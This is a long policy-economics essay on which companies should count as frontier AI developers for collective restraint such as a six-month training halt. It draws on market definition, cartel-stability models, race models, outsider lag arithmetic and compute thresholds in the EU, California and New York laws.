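# Which companies count as frontier AI developers for industry self-regulation

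## What a relevant market is and why self-regulation needs one

A frontier AI developer is a company or other organisation that trains some of the most advanced AI models of its time. The term has no settled boundary, partly because the frontier moves as developers train better models, as Sexton notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026). This vagueness does little harm for most purposes, but it matters when people propose that frontier developers hold back together. Two such proposals appeared in July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a US-led standards body that could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among "Frontier Labs". Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200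 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

Any plan for industry self-regulation needs a list of members. Competition authorities have spent decades on a problem that looks similar, deciding which sellers belong in the same market, so their method is the obvious place to start. But only part of it suits AI developers, and applying the rest would produce the wrong list.

### Self-regulation and collective restraint

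Industry self-regulation means that companies write rules for their own industry and agree to follow them, with or without help from government. The age ratings on American video games come from such a scheme, one of 23 case studies in *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD lists free-riders as a common weakness. These are businesses that stay out and avoid the cost of complying, but still benefit if the scheme keeps formal regulation away. The review also found that low participation can make a scheme useless, while having few companies makes a scheme easier to run. Adding companies to improve coverage therefore also makes the scheme harder to manage. The OECD left out areas where self-regulation had failed, and nobody had independently evaluated most of its cases, so its findings are more useful as a checklist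 than as evidence of how often such schemes succeed.

Collective restraint is narrower. It is an agreement among competitors not to do something that each would otherwise do. AI developers have a shared motive for it because one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues, using the example of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. The same paper predicts that each developer will cut corners anyway, since its competitors would bear most of the losses. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

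American distillers, for example, kept liquor commercials off television for 48 years by voluntary agreement. In March 1996 Seagram aired a Crown Royal whiskey commercial on cable, and in June it ran the same commercial on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas. Seagram complained that the ban penalised distillers while beer and wine faced no restrictions, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Other News* (1996). President Clinton asked the industry to keep the ban, but Seagram bought more airtime, and a growing number of liquor executives had come to see the ban as a handicap against beer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. The distillers' trade body then dropped the ban, citing competition from beer and wine advertisers, as Supermarket News reported.

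Here, "the club" means the companies that an agreement is supposed to cover, and an "outsider" is any company that it doesn't bind. The distillers' club left out the brewers, who went on advertising, and this gave every distiller a constant reason to leave. But it can't fully explain why the ban ended, because the ban lasted 48 years and brewers were on television for most of them. Seagram also had a brand, Chivas Regal, that was losing sales.

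Suppose a club of AI companies agrees that for six months its members will not build or release models stronger than today's best. (Whether competitors may lawfully promise this is a separate question. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says a mutual pause "may function like a coordinated output restraint".) Which companies would have to join for the pause to achieve anything?

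### How competition law defines a market

In competition law, a relevant market is the set of products and places in which sellers constrain one another. Authorities usually define one to judge something else, such as how much competition a merger would remove.

The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024) defines a market by product and geography. The product market contains everything that customers regard as interchangeable, given what the products do, what they cost and what people use them for. The geographic market is the area in which competitive conditions are similar enough to assess together. The Notice also warns that businesses use the word "market" much more loosely. A company with rivals on every continent may say that it competes in a global market, even though a buyer in Europe may not be able to switch to all of them. The Department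 of Justice's *Market Definition*, part of the 2023 US merger guidelines, lists transport costs, language, regulation, trade barriers and familiarity among the things that can confine buyers to a region. It accepts that the edges of a market may be fuzzy and that a broad market can contain several narrow ones.

Authorities often use a thought experiment, the hypothetical monopolist test, to check whether a proposed group of products is wide enough. They ask whether a company that was the only seller of every product in the group, now and in future, could profit from a small, lasting price rise if prices outside the group stayed the same. American authorities often use a rise of 5%, and European ones often use 5% to 10%. If the rise would be profitable, the group is a market. If it would lose money because too many buyers would leave, the group omits important substitutes, so the authority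 adds the next closest ones and repeats the test.

Some simple numbers from the economist David Scheffman (2003) show how this works. The sellers in the group sell 100,000 units at 1 dollar each, and each unit costs 65 cents to supply. They earn 35 cents a unit, or 35,000 dollars. After a 5% price rise they earn 40 cents a unit, and at 40 cents they need to sell only 87,500 units to make the same 35,000 dollars. The hypothetical monopolist can therefore lose up to 12.5% of its sales before the price rise stops paying. Economists call this break-even point the critical loss. For a 10% rise it is 22.2%. The general formula, which Harris gives in *Recent Observations About Critical Loss Analysis*, is

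critical loss = Y ÷ (Y + CM)

where Y is the price rise and CM is the margin, both as percentages of the original price. Here that gives 5 ÷ (5 + 35), or 12.5%.

The second step is to estimate how many sales the group would actually lose. If it would lose 8%, the 5% rise is profitable and the group is a market, but if it would lose 20%, the group is too narrow. Harris describes a proposed merger of the only two hospitals in Poplar Bluff, a small city in Missouri. Their margins were around 60%, so the critical loss for a 5% rise was 7% to 8%. Patient records indicated that far more patients than that could choose other hospitals, and the appeals court let the merger go ahead. In an earlier case about PVC, the critical loss was 10% or 15%, depending on the type of plastic. American customers would have shifted more of their purchases than that to foreign suppliers, and the court found a US-only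 market too narrow.

High margins make the critical loss small, which tends to favour wide markets and merging companies. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro objected that high margins are also a sign of loyal customers, so the actual loss should be small too. Harris, a consultant who defends the method, rejected that presumption. The Department of Justice has since taken a position closer to Katz and Shapiro's. Under its guidelines, high margins normally indicate a smaller predicted loss, unless the companies are already coordinating.

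A more basic difficulty for AI is that the price test is hard to apply to free products and in highly innovative industries, as the European Commission concedes. A free chatbot raises both problems. In its case about Google's Android system, the Commission looked at a small, lasting drop in quality instead of a price rise. The American guidelines likewise allow for a worsening of "innovative effort". This is the part of market definition closest to the sample agreement, because a six-month halt on stronger models reduces innovative effort. One could ask whether a single owner of all the club's developers would lose too many customers by imposing such a halt.

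### Buyers who switch and developers who carry on

Harris describes a market as a group of producers who could exercise market power if they coordinated. A self-regulatory club is similar, but its coordination would fail for a different reason. A price rise fails when too many buyers go elsewhere, so market definition depends on where buyers would turn. A halt on stronger models fails when somebody builds one anyway, so the relevant developers are those who could defeat the halt's purpose by carrying on. That group can include developers outside the market and leave out some within it.

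Suppose an insurance company is choosing between two customer-service assistants, one running on a leading model and the other on a small model that is good enough for the job. If the insurer sees them as interchangeable, they are in the same market. But the small model's developer may have no prospect of surpassing today's best models within six months, in which case leaving it out of a halt would not weaken the halt. This is even clearer for a company that only resells other developers' models, since it competes for the same customers without training any models itself.

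A developer might train an extremely strong model and use it only in-house, or sell it only in a country where the other developers don't operate. It would share no buyers with them, so under the usual method it would be in a different market or in none. But it could still exceed the ceiling that the halt was supposed to enforce.

Market definition also tends to leave out potential entrants. The Department of Justice says that it looks "solely" at buyers' ability and willingness to switch, and that other suppliers' responses are considered elsewhere in the analysis. The European Commission sometimes counts suppliers who could switch production. It put different grades of stainless steel in one market, for example, because steelmakers could move between them quickly and cheaply. But it leaves out companies that might enter later. When it examined a merger of the office suppliers Staples and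 Office Depot, it assessed Amazon as a possible entrant to the business of supplying companies under contract, but did not add Amazon's retail sales to the market shares. This is sensible if the concern is next year's prices. Under a six-month halt, however, the concern is a developer with the chips and staff to catch up in five months, even if it has no customers yet.

Scheffman's monopolist can lose an eighth of its sales and still break even, but how much leakage a halt can tolerate depends on its purpose. One outsider with no sales is enough to defeat a halt meant to keep a dangerous capability from existing. A halt with a more modest purpose, such as giving safety researchers time to study the most widely used models, could still work despite a few small outsiders.

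Competition authorities change the set of companies they consider when their question changes. When the European Commission reviewed the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont, it examined prices in national markets for finished crop-protection products. It examined research into new active ingredients across the whole industry, and for groups of crops and pests on a scale at least as wide as the European Economic Area. A halt on AI development requires something much closer to the research analysis.

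Buyers still matter. The distillers' ban came under strain because members believed they were losing customers to brewers, and an AI developer that loses customers during a halt will be similarly tempted to abandon it. A planner therefore needs to know which companies compete for members' customers, to judge whether members will keep to the halt, and which compete with them in development, to judge whether keeping to it will accomplish anything.

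### Four candidate definitions

People who write rules for frontier AI have mostly looked for a measurable proxy for "most advanced". Toner and Fist, summarising workshops held by two Washington research centres, discussed training compute, benchmark results and large numbers of users as possible criteria. Another way to divide the field is by whether models are openly available.

Under the first definition, a developer is at the frontier if it has trained a model with more than a set amount of computation. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. Laws in the EU, California and New York already use compute thresholds. These thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and because models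 tend to become more capable as compute rises. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better training methods can also produce a strong model with less compute.

The second definition is based on capability, and counts a developer as frontier if its best model scores near the top on benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, used to compare models. A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Hassabis would give "Frontier Lab" status to any organisation whose models meet benchmark criteria, whatever its country. This definition still requires a choice about how close to the top a model must score. Toner and Fist distinguish a "thin" frontier, which includes only models with unprecedented capabilities or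 scale, from a "thicker" one that also includes models somewhat behind.

The third definition includes a developer if enough people use its models. It is the closest of the four to a market in the ordinary sense. The EU's AI Act lists the number of users among the factors officials may weigh when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

The fourth sorts developers by whether they let anyone download their models. Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and customers send requests to them. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and usually modify it. The developer can't recall published weights, so a promise to stop releasing new models wouldn't affect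 copies already downloaded.

### What to count: models, developers or corporate groups

Compute and benchmark scores are properties of models, but companies sign the agreements. Counting models would also count a company with three strong models three times. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, therefore has to connect models to companies in its own rules. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide deployment for at least 12 months. According to its *Membership*, member firms must show that they can "develop or deploy at scale" such models. The word "deploy" could let in a company that distributes frontier models without training any.

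The developer is the natural unit for a halt on training because it decides whether a training run goes ahead. But a developer may be part of a larger company. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. If only xAI promised to halt training, SpaceX could move the work to another division, so the promise has to cover the whole corporate group.

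Minority stakes are harder to classify. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, but all three investors also train their own models. Treating each investor and its developer as one group would merge Google with Anthropic, although the two compete to build the strongest model. Counting them separately better reflects who controls the training, but each company would then have to join the agreement itself, because Anthropic's signature would not bind Amazon, or vice versa.

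## How to tell whether a boundary makes restraint feasible

A definition of "frontier developer" makes collective restraint feasible only if the companies it includes would keep their promise to hold back and the companies it excludes could not soon undo the result.

### The sample agreement

Boundaries are easier to compare if the promise stays the same, so the test case throughout is the six-month halt described earlier, called the sample agreement. Members agree not to build or release any model above a ceiling, set by the best model in existence on the day the halt starts. The agreement covers building because a member that only delayed its releases could train in private for six months and come out far ahead. Members can keep selling their existing models, and those behind the leader can keep improving until they reach the ceiling, so the leader gives up the most.

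Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed the general idea of slowing down within nine hours on 12 September 2026. The obstacles include competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). An endorsement also requires little of a company until everybody has agreed on who slows down, by how much and for how long.

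Lighter duties, such as testing models before release or reporting incidents, depend much less on every developer taking part than a halt does. If developers responsible for 80% of AI use agree to test their models, the tests still catch problems in that 80%, even though the other 20% stays untested. But if the same developers agree to a halt and one outsider builds a stronger model, the halt no longer limits how capable AI becomes.

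A company can take on some lighter duties alone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" without waiting for competitors, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow. According to ABC News, Amodei also ranked possible agreements between governments by feasibility. He considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, like making biological weapons, the most feasible, joint testing before release harder, and a "speed limit" on models that can build better versions of themselves harder still. The sample agreement is at the hard end of that range, so a boundary that doesn't work for a halt might still work well for incident reporting.

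### Why members would keep the promise

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written by company employees, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Economists have long studied a similar problem. Sellers would all earn more if they all kept prices high, but each gains by undercutting the rest, and none can go to court when another seller does so. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets out the standard model.

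Suppose *n* firms sell the same product at the same unit cost, and every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. Competition normally pushes the price down to cost, so no firm makes a profit. If all the firms keep the price above cost instead, they earn a joint profit of π in each period and split it equally. A firm that cheats undercuts the others slightly and takes the whole π for one period. After that, the firms no longer trust each other, and the price falls to cost and stays there.

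Whether cheating pays depends on how much a firm cares about later profits. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one euro of profit in the next period. If a firm faces no risk and can borrow freely at an interest rate R, then δ = 1 ÷ (1 + R), so a rate of 25% per period gives 0.8. Keeping the promise forever is worth

(π ÷ n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π ÷ (n × (1 − δ))

and cheating is worth π. Keeping the promise is at least as good when n × (1 − δ) is no more than 1, which means

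δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

| Equal members | Lowest discount factor that sustains the agreement | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 20% |
| 12 | 0.92 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 5% |

Larger clubs need more patient members. Each member gets a smaller share of the profit, so it loses less if the agreement collapses. It can also gain more by cheating because there are more competitors to take customers from.

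A "period" is the time the other members need to notice cheating and respond. If firms discount the future at 20% a year and need a year to respond, the agreement can have at most six equal members. The limit rises to 11 if they can respond in six months, and to 66 if they can respond in one month. A planner who can't reduce the number of members can still improve the agreement's chances by making cheating quicker to detect.

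Collusion in this model also depends on firms expecting to meet again, as Ivaldi and colleagues point out. A single six-month halt with a fixed last day is weak for this reason, because near the end a member has little future cooperation to lose by breaking it. Something valuable after the halt, such as a second halt or continued access to shared safety work, has to depend on members' compliance during it.

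### Where AI differs from a price cartel

AI developers aren't equal, and in the simple model a firm with a share *s* of the joint profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s. A member with 5% of the profit in a club of three therefore has to be as patient as a member of an equal club of 20. Unequal shares usually reflect differences in cost or quality, which also make restraint harder to sustain for the stronger firms. A firm with a better or cheaper product has less to fear from a price war because it can survive one more easily than its competitors can.

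In a race, the company behind may be the more reluctant one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of competition between countries, gives the condition under which a player will pause if the other side also pauses:

C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−B)) × P ÷ (1 − s) − 1

A boundary that includes companies further behind the leader takes in members with more reason to refuse to pause. Suppose two players each choose whether to race or pause. Winning is worth 1, and C is how bad a catastrophe would be on the same scale. W is the loss from being beaten, P is a player's chance of being beaten if both sides behave alike, B is the boost to its odds from racing while the other side pauses, and s is the chance that a player who races and wins avoids catastrophe. If W = 1, B = 1 and s = 0.9, a front-runner with a 30% chance of losing will pause if a catastrophe would be at least about 0.9 times as bad as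 winning is good. A laggard with a 70% chance of losing will pause only if it would be at least about 3.4 times as bad.

Secrecy is a bigger problem. A seller usually notices when a competitor cuts prices, because it loses customers, but a training run can go unnoticed outside the company until the model comes out. Ivaldi and colleagues considered collusion on research and development "very unlikely" because R&D is hard to monitor and its results are uncertain and slow to arrive. Uncertainty can also produce false alarms. In one version of their model, two firms can't tell whether a bad period means that demand vanished or that the other firm cheated. To deter cheating, they have to start an occasional price war even when nobody has cheated. If demand vanishes in more than half of all periods, the firms can't sustain the agreement, however patient they are.

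Restraint is also harder to sustain if a cheater could win outright. Ivaldi and colleagues modeled two firms with a chance ρ, in each period, that one makes an innovation that drives the other out of the market. The discount factor required for collusion rises from 1/2 to 1 ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ)), which is 0.63 if ρ is 20% and 0.83 if ρ is 40%. At 50% it reaches 1, and collusion is impossible unless firms value the distant future exactly as much as the present. The problem would be worse in an AI halt, because the innovation would be the reward for cheating rather than a chance event. If a member believes that six months of secret training would give it a permanent lead, the threat of a renewed race won't deter it.

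But AI developers share a danger that distillers and cement makers don't. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two profit-maximising firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to maximum speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, *g*, of that maximum. Whenever the stronger firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

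Everything then depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single rate of disaster:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent joint restraint cannot last;
- between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint can each sustain themselves;
- above (1 − g)α, restraint can sustain itself, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed cannot.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one example the disaster rate is 0.9, which falls between them, so both racing and restraint are possible. Relative to its starting profit, a leader whose rival will race regardless earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off if both held back. This describes the AI industry's predicament better than the price model does, because the difficulty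 is what each company expects the others to do.

Hidden progress also makes restraint harder in this model. A firm that keeps a new capability secret until deployment can build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint then lasts only if the rival's delay in reacting is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay, so one of the lighter duties could help sustain the heavier one. However, their model has only two firms and no outsiders, and both firms always know how far safety has advanced. Real developers disagree about the danger, and a company that thinks the danger is small will behave as it would in the low-risk case.

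### How many is too many

Laboratory experiments give some idea of how many firms it takes before restraint becomes difficult. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviews earlier experiments and reports a new series that used the same design with two, three, four and five firms. The experiments used Cournot markets, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and total output determines the price. Firms that collude produce little and share a high profit. The benchmark for firms that don't collude is the Nash level, at which no firm could gain by changing only its own output.

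Pairs managed some collusion. Groups of three tended to produce at the Nash level, and groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced at or above it. With a straight-line demand curve and a constant unit cost, the competitive output is the amount at which price falls to cost. Firms maximize their joint profit by producing half that amount, however many firms there are. The Nash level is two-thirds of the competitive output for two firms and four-fifths for four. Groups of four therefore failed to collude even though they had more to gain from it than pairs did.

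Later work mostly supports this. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several studies, including one by Fonseca and colleagues in which collusion increased as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Waichman and colleagues found more collusion between two firms than among three, but the difference was not significant when the participants were managers. Practice doesn't seem to help larger groups collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods, following an earlier experiment in which competitive markets had slowly turned collusive. Pairs turned collusive, but no group of four did so permanently, and average output in those groups stayed above the Nash level.

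These results are probably too pessimistic for an AI club. The findings of Fonseca and of Waichman come from treatments in which participants could not communicate, whereas AI companies can talk, sign a document and pay somebody to check on them. The participants also faced no shared risk of disaster. The experiments do show that four competitors are unlikely to develop restraint on their own, even with a long time to learn, so a club of four or more needs an explicit agreement and some way to check on its members.

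Companies may still decline to sign an agreement that nobody can break. Selten's *A simple model of imperfect competition* (1973) analyses a market in which firms first decide, without knowing the others' decisions, whether to take part in cartel bargaining. Those who take part each propose a set of production limits, and a set becomes binding if every firm it covers has proposed it. All the firms then choose their output. Selten found that five firms mark the dividing line between few and many, even though cheating is impossible in the model.

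A simplified calculation with his demand curve shows why. Suppose the profit margin per unit is 1 − X, where X is total output. If all *n* firms join the cartel, they produce 1/2 in total and each earns 1/(4n). If one firm stays out and the others still limit themselves to 1/2 in total, the outsider's best response is to produce 1/4. This leaves a margin of 1/4, so the outsider earns 1/16. With four firms, each member of the full cartel also earns 1/16, so staying out gains nothing. With five, each member earns only 1/20 and would earn more by staying out.

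Selten made the general point that forming a cartel is profitable, but with enough competitors, staying out of a cartel that others form may be even more profitable. An AI developer might similarly let its competitors halt, take on their impatient customers and perhaps gain the lead. A shared danger weakens this temptation only for a company that expects its own refusal to make the halt fail.

### How soon outsiders could undo it

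The outsider half of the test needs only simple arithmetic. Say that members stop for T months and that the best outsider trails the best member by L months. This gap is the lag. It means that the outsider reaches today's top level L months from now if it keeps its usual pace. (Measuring real lags is a separate job, and the answer depends on the benchmark.)

Members stand still at today's level during the halt. The outsider is below that level until month L, so until then the best model anywhere is no stronger than it was at the start. After month L the outsider sets a new record. If the halt ends before month L, members start moving again first. The best model anywhere therefore stands still for

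the smaller of T and L

For the sample agreement, T is six months. If an outsider lags members by two months, the halt produces a two-month standstill, and the outsider then leads for the remaining four months. A four-month lag produces a four-month standstill. With a 12-month lag, the standstill lasts the full six months, and the outsider ends the halt still six months behind the level at which members stopped. But that halt uses up half of the members' lead, so a second six-month halt straight afterwards would end just as the outsider drew level, and a third would produce no standstill.

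The lag also equals the delay that remains when the halt ends. With a two-month lag, the best model in month six is as strong as the best one would otherwise have been in month four. Members have halted for six months to delay progress by two, although a delay of even a few weeks might be useful at the right moment.

The bound depends heavily on the outsider keeping its pace, but an outsider that has been learning from members' models would slow down. One way to learn from them is distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger models stop improving, there is less to copy. Anthropic has argued that distillation and the evasion of export controls let Chinese developers trail closely, and that closing both routes might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with those developers and wants stricter controls, so its estimate isn't neutral.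 But if it is even roughly right, the lag that people measure today is shorter than it would be if outsiders couldn't copy the leaders' models.

Other outsiders would speed up. Customers who want the newest model would move to whoever still offers one, investors would follow them, and engineers who didn't want to wait six months might too. The money from those customers and investors would help fund the development that the halt was meant to stop.

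If the outsider moves at *v* times its usual speed during the halt, it closes the gap in L/v months, and the standstill lasts T or L/v months, whichever is shorter.

| Lag at the start | Standstill at half speed | Standstill at usual speed | Standstill at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 4 months | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

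A 12-month lag is long enough even if the outsider doubles its speed. A four-month lag could produce anything from a full success to a two-month interruption, depending on a quantity that nobody can measure in advance. For the sample agreement, a planner should therefore want a lag of at least six months, and one closer to 12 would be comfortable. Publishing a model's weights complicates the calculation further, because outsiders can then start from a member's work.

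### Narrow clubs and wide clubs

A small club is easier to hold together, but it leaves closer rivals outside. In a hypothetical field, the three leading developers are two months ahead of the fourth, the top six are four months ahead of the seventh, and the top 12 are a year ahead of everyone else. A club of three needs a discount factor of only 0.67 and allows two months of restraint before an outsider catches up. A club of six needs 0.83 and allows four months. A club of 12 allows the full six months but needs 0.92. It also includes laggards, who may have more reason to refuse and to hope that others will sign without them.

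The small club's advantage is smaller than it looks, because members can see the outsiders too. Ivaldi and colleagues worked through a case in which an outside innovator might wipe out both incumbents in any period, with probability ρ. Extending their algebra from two firms to *n*, the condition becomes

δ × (1 − ρ) ≥ 1 − 1/n

Even perfectly patient members of a three-firm club would abandon restraint if ρ were above one-third. The limit is one-sixth for six members and one-twelfth for 12. Larger clubs can tolerate less of this danger, but they should also face less of it because the developers most likely to innovate are already members. A three-firm club with a strong fourth developer two months behind might well collapse before that developer overtook any member. The distillers had a milder version of this problem with the brewers.

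Widening the club helps only if the most advanced outsider joins, because the formula uses that company's lag. If the sixth to twelfth developers join while the fifth stays out, the club becomes harder to manage and gains no time. Differences in nationality make such a gap quite likely. Amodei's plan includes coordination with "authoritarian governments", and he acknowledged that getting China to cooperate would be difficult. If a Chinese developer four months behind the leaders can't or won't join, then at its usual pace it limits the halt to four months, however many American companies sign.

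## Defining frontier developers by training compute

The quickest way to decide which companies a halt should cover would be to use an existing legal threshold for training compute. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

A rough calculation shows that a company doesn't need to be very large to cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, an Nvidia H100 chip costs $24,000 to $48,000 with its server and networking. If training uses 40% of the chip's top speed, a developer needs about 29,000 of them for 100 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Buying them would cost $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion, but at Epoch's depreciation rate of 36% a year, they would lose only about $70 million to $140 million of their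 value in 100 days. For 10^25 FLOP, the loss would be a tenth of that, or about $7 million to $14 million. Salaries, electricity and failed runs cost extra.

### The legal thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

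The Commission began enforcing the rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before release, restrict its access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also apply to models that companies never release.

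The European threshold dates from 2023, and pressure to change it has been building. The regulatory news service MLex reported that in summer 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states on an update, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models looked likely to cross the threshold within months.

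California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains two tests:

- A "frontier developer" has trained, or has started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.
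- A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

Most of the heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to large developers. The law requires a state department to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update its definitions. The department must consider whether a company could tell before training that it will qualify, and whether outsiders could check.

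The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's 10^26 training-compute threshold. An earlier Senate text required a frontier model's compute to have cost more than $100 million, and it covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. The amended act has no distillation clause. It also replaces a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the scopes of the two laws as identical.

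The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both state laws could still face federal challenges. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard".

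In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for mandatory outside testing of models "above a threshold of compute". He gave no figure but pointed readers to a legislative proposal from his company, Anthropic (2026). The proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

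### Twelve developers above 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act, as reproduced by DATUREX, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. But the fullest public data come from Epoch AI, which has identified 33 models, from 12 organisations, that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Its entries end in mid-2025, and there seems to be no newer count of similar breadth.

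| Developer | Models above 10^25 | Highest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |

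Seven of the 12 companies are American, three are Chinese (Zhipu, ByteDance and Huawei), one is French (Mistral) and one is Saudi (Aramco, the state oil company). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models.

Few people would call all 12 companies frontier developers. Inflection reported a round figure of 10^25 FLOP for one model, and Epoch assumed the same for the other. The EU's threshold is "greater than" 10^25, so a strict reading might exclude Inflection. Inflection also trained both models before most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024, but a rule that covers anyone who "has trained" a large model applies indefinitely.

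The companies missing from the list matter more for a halt. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of China's best-known developers, don't appear, and neither do Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch did search two China-focused leaderboards for Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a fifth below the threshold. Epoch also found 22 models that it thinks fall below the threshold but can't confidently rule out, so the true count for mid-2025 may have been higher than 12.

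Epoch's numerical estimates put only two developers, xAI and Anthropic, above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI and Google may also have crossed it, but Epoch gives no figure for several of their newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A law can still use this threshold, because OpenAI and Google know their own totals and have to comply. Competitors negotiating a halt, however, would have to trust the totals they report to each other.

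### Why a fixed threshold lets in more developers every year

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training run has been growing about 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would equal 22% of the largest run a year later and less than 5% after two years. Every developer with a run above the threshold would then count as a frontier developer, even if it used a small fraction of the compute in the largest run.

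Epoch has projected how many "notable" models, such as those with record results, many citations or heavy use, will exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute. It estimated the largest training run in each future year from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of training runs. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum as it has been since 2010. The middle scenario has 10 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030.

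If investment stalls and only one or two developers keep up, Epoch expects about 10 such models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investment surges and spreads across many developers, it expects about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold and 45 to 148 will exceed the American one by the end of 2028 (90% confidence intervals).

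All these figures count models, but a club's members are companies. Epoch leaves forecasting the number of developers to future work. Its table lists 33 models from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each. At that ratio, 30 models would come from about 11 developers, and 235 models from about 85. In the pricing model described earlier, a club of 85 equal members needs a discount factor of 0.99, meaning that members must value the next period's profits almost as much as the current period's.

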